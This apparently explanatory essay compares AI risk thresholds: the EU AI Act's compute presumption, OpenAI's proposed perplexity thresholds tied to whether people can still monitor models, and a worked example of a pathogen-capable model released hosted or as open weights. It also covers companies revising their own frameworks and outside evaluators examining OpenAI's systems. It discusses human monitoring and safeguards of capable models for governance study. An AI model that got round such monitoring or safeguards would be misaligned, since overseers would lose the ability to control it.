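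The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A provider can still release a model above the threshold, but it must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The model with 100 billion parameters from the earlier example is just above the EU threshold but used only about an eighth of the compute needed to reach California's.

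### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed perplexity, together with other evaluations, as another basis for thresholds that all developers could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better predictions. If a model gave the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be its inverse, 4.

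OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". Under its proposal, developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold. The criteria at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because monitoring has become harder as models have become more capable.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. Even without these problems, perplexity would be too general to identify particular dangers. Two models could have almost the same perplexity even if only one developer had filtered virology out of the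 training data. Perplexity might therefore replace compute as a first filter, but it couldn't replace tests of dangerous capabilities.

### One guarded model under each rule

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. Without safeguards, the model would let novices make a known pathogen and raise the yearly probability of a disaster by 1 percentage point. Refusals, monitoring and access checks on the company's hosted service prevent 95% of that increase, leaving 0.05 percentage points. Publishing the weights would remove these safeguards.

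The table compares the two forms of release. The rows for OpenAI's frameworks assume that the company has adopted them, and the entries that depend on words like "unreasonable" are only likely outcomes.

| Rule | Hosted with safeguards | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limit of 0.1 percentage point | Allowed | Not allowed |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High: allowed if the safeguards are sufficient | High: probably not allowed |
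| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Tier 2: allowed if the remaining risk is acceptable | Tier 2: probably not allowed |
| SB 1047, early drafts | Hazardous capability: allowed only with safeguards that leave no unreasonable risk | Probably not allowed |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Allowed unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Probably not allowed |
| SB 53 | Allowed if the company follows and publishes its framework | The same |
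| RAISE Act, final text | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Allowed, with duties to assess and reduce systemic risk | The same duties, but much harder to meet |

The hosted model could satisfy every rule, although the rules require different things of the company. Early drafts of SB 1047 would have required the company to treat the model as hazardous because of its capabilities, however good the safeguards were. The final text based its requirements on the risk that remained with safeguards in place. GPT-6 Cyber is a real example of a dangerous model released under safeguards.

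The rules differ more over the published weights. SB 53 would let the company publish them if its own framework allowed it, while a risk limit would forbid publication regardless of the framework. The result under a risk limit also depends on how accurately the company measures its safeguards. If they prevented only 85% of the increase instead of 95%, the hosted model would add 0.15 point and also exceed the limit.

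### Can companies hold themselves to their thresholds?

One objection is that the levels are so vague that two honest evaluators could disagree about whether help is "meaningful" or a target is "reasonably hardened". OpenAI could reply that laws also use words like "reasonable", and that an exact score can stop being useful when a developer trains its next model on similar questions. But courts gradually clarify what "reasonable" means and publish their reasons, while a company's safety group mostly works in private.

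OpenAI could make its levels clearer by publishing examples of results that would and wouldn't count as High. The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives some examples of what models can do at each tier, but doesn't specify how well they would have to do it. SB 53 may discourage companies from being more precise, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework and vague commitments are harder to break.

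Another objection is that companies revise thresholds when their models approach them. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, two weeks after announcing a rewrite of the framework but before the new version was ready. The existing version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI may have met this requirement, since it described safeguards for Astra when it announced the rating, but it was still working out the standard while applying it. Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold raises a similar concern.

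Companies have good reason to revise their frameworks, because they learn more about the dangers as they build and test models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document". Constantin reports that OpenAI concluded in August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Some of the changes since then, such as the new safety reviews, have made the rules stricter.

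Koessler and colleagues favour setting thresholds in advance partly because companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable. A threshold doesn't prevent this if the company can loosen it when a model gets close. Companies could apply stricter thresholds immediately, but looser ones only to models they haven't started training.

The most serious objection is that developers judge themselves. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state Attorney General's Office alleged in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the attorney general called the hack one of 80 known incidents and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit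 appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

These are allegations, but the break-in shows a limit of release thresholds, because it happened during testing, before anyone had to decide whether to release the models. The state's claims include public nuisance and unfair competition, which don't depend on a model reaching a particular level of capability.

Outside assessment could make companies' judgements more trustworthy. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its systems. Depending on the assessment, the firms can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that this falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access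 as employees.

Apollo's agreement allows a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions, so readers should be able to tell when something important is missing. Apollo's role is to assess and report, and OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

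Koessler and colleagues suggest making risk estimates harder to manipulate by asking different assessors about different steps, such as obtaining, growing and releasing a pathogen. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust the estimate to reach a desired total. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, which makes sense because the public bears the risk. A regulator would need its own experts to check companies' estimates, and the industry would lobby it, but it wouldn't make money from releasing the model. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act let companies decide how much risk is acceptable.
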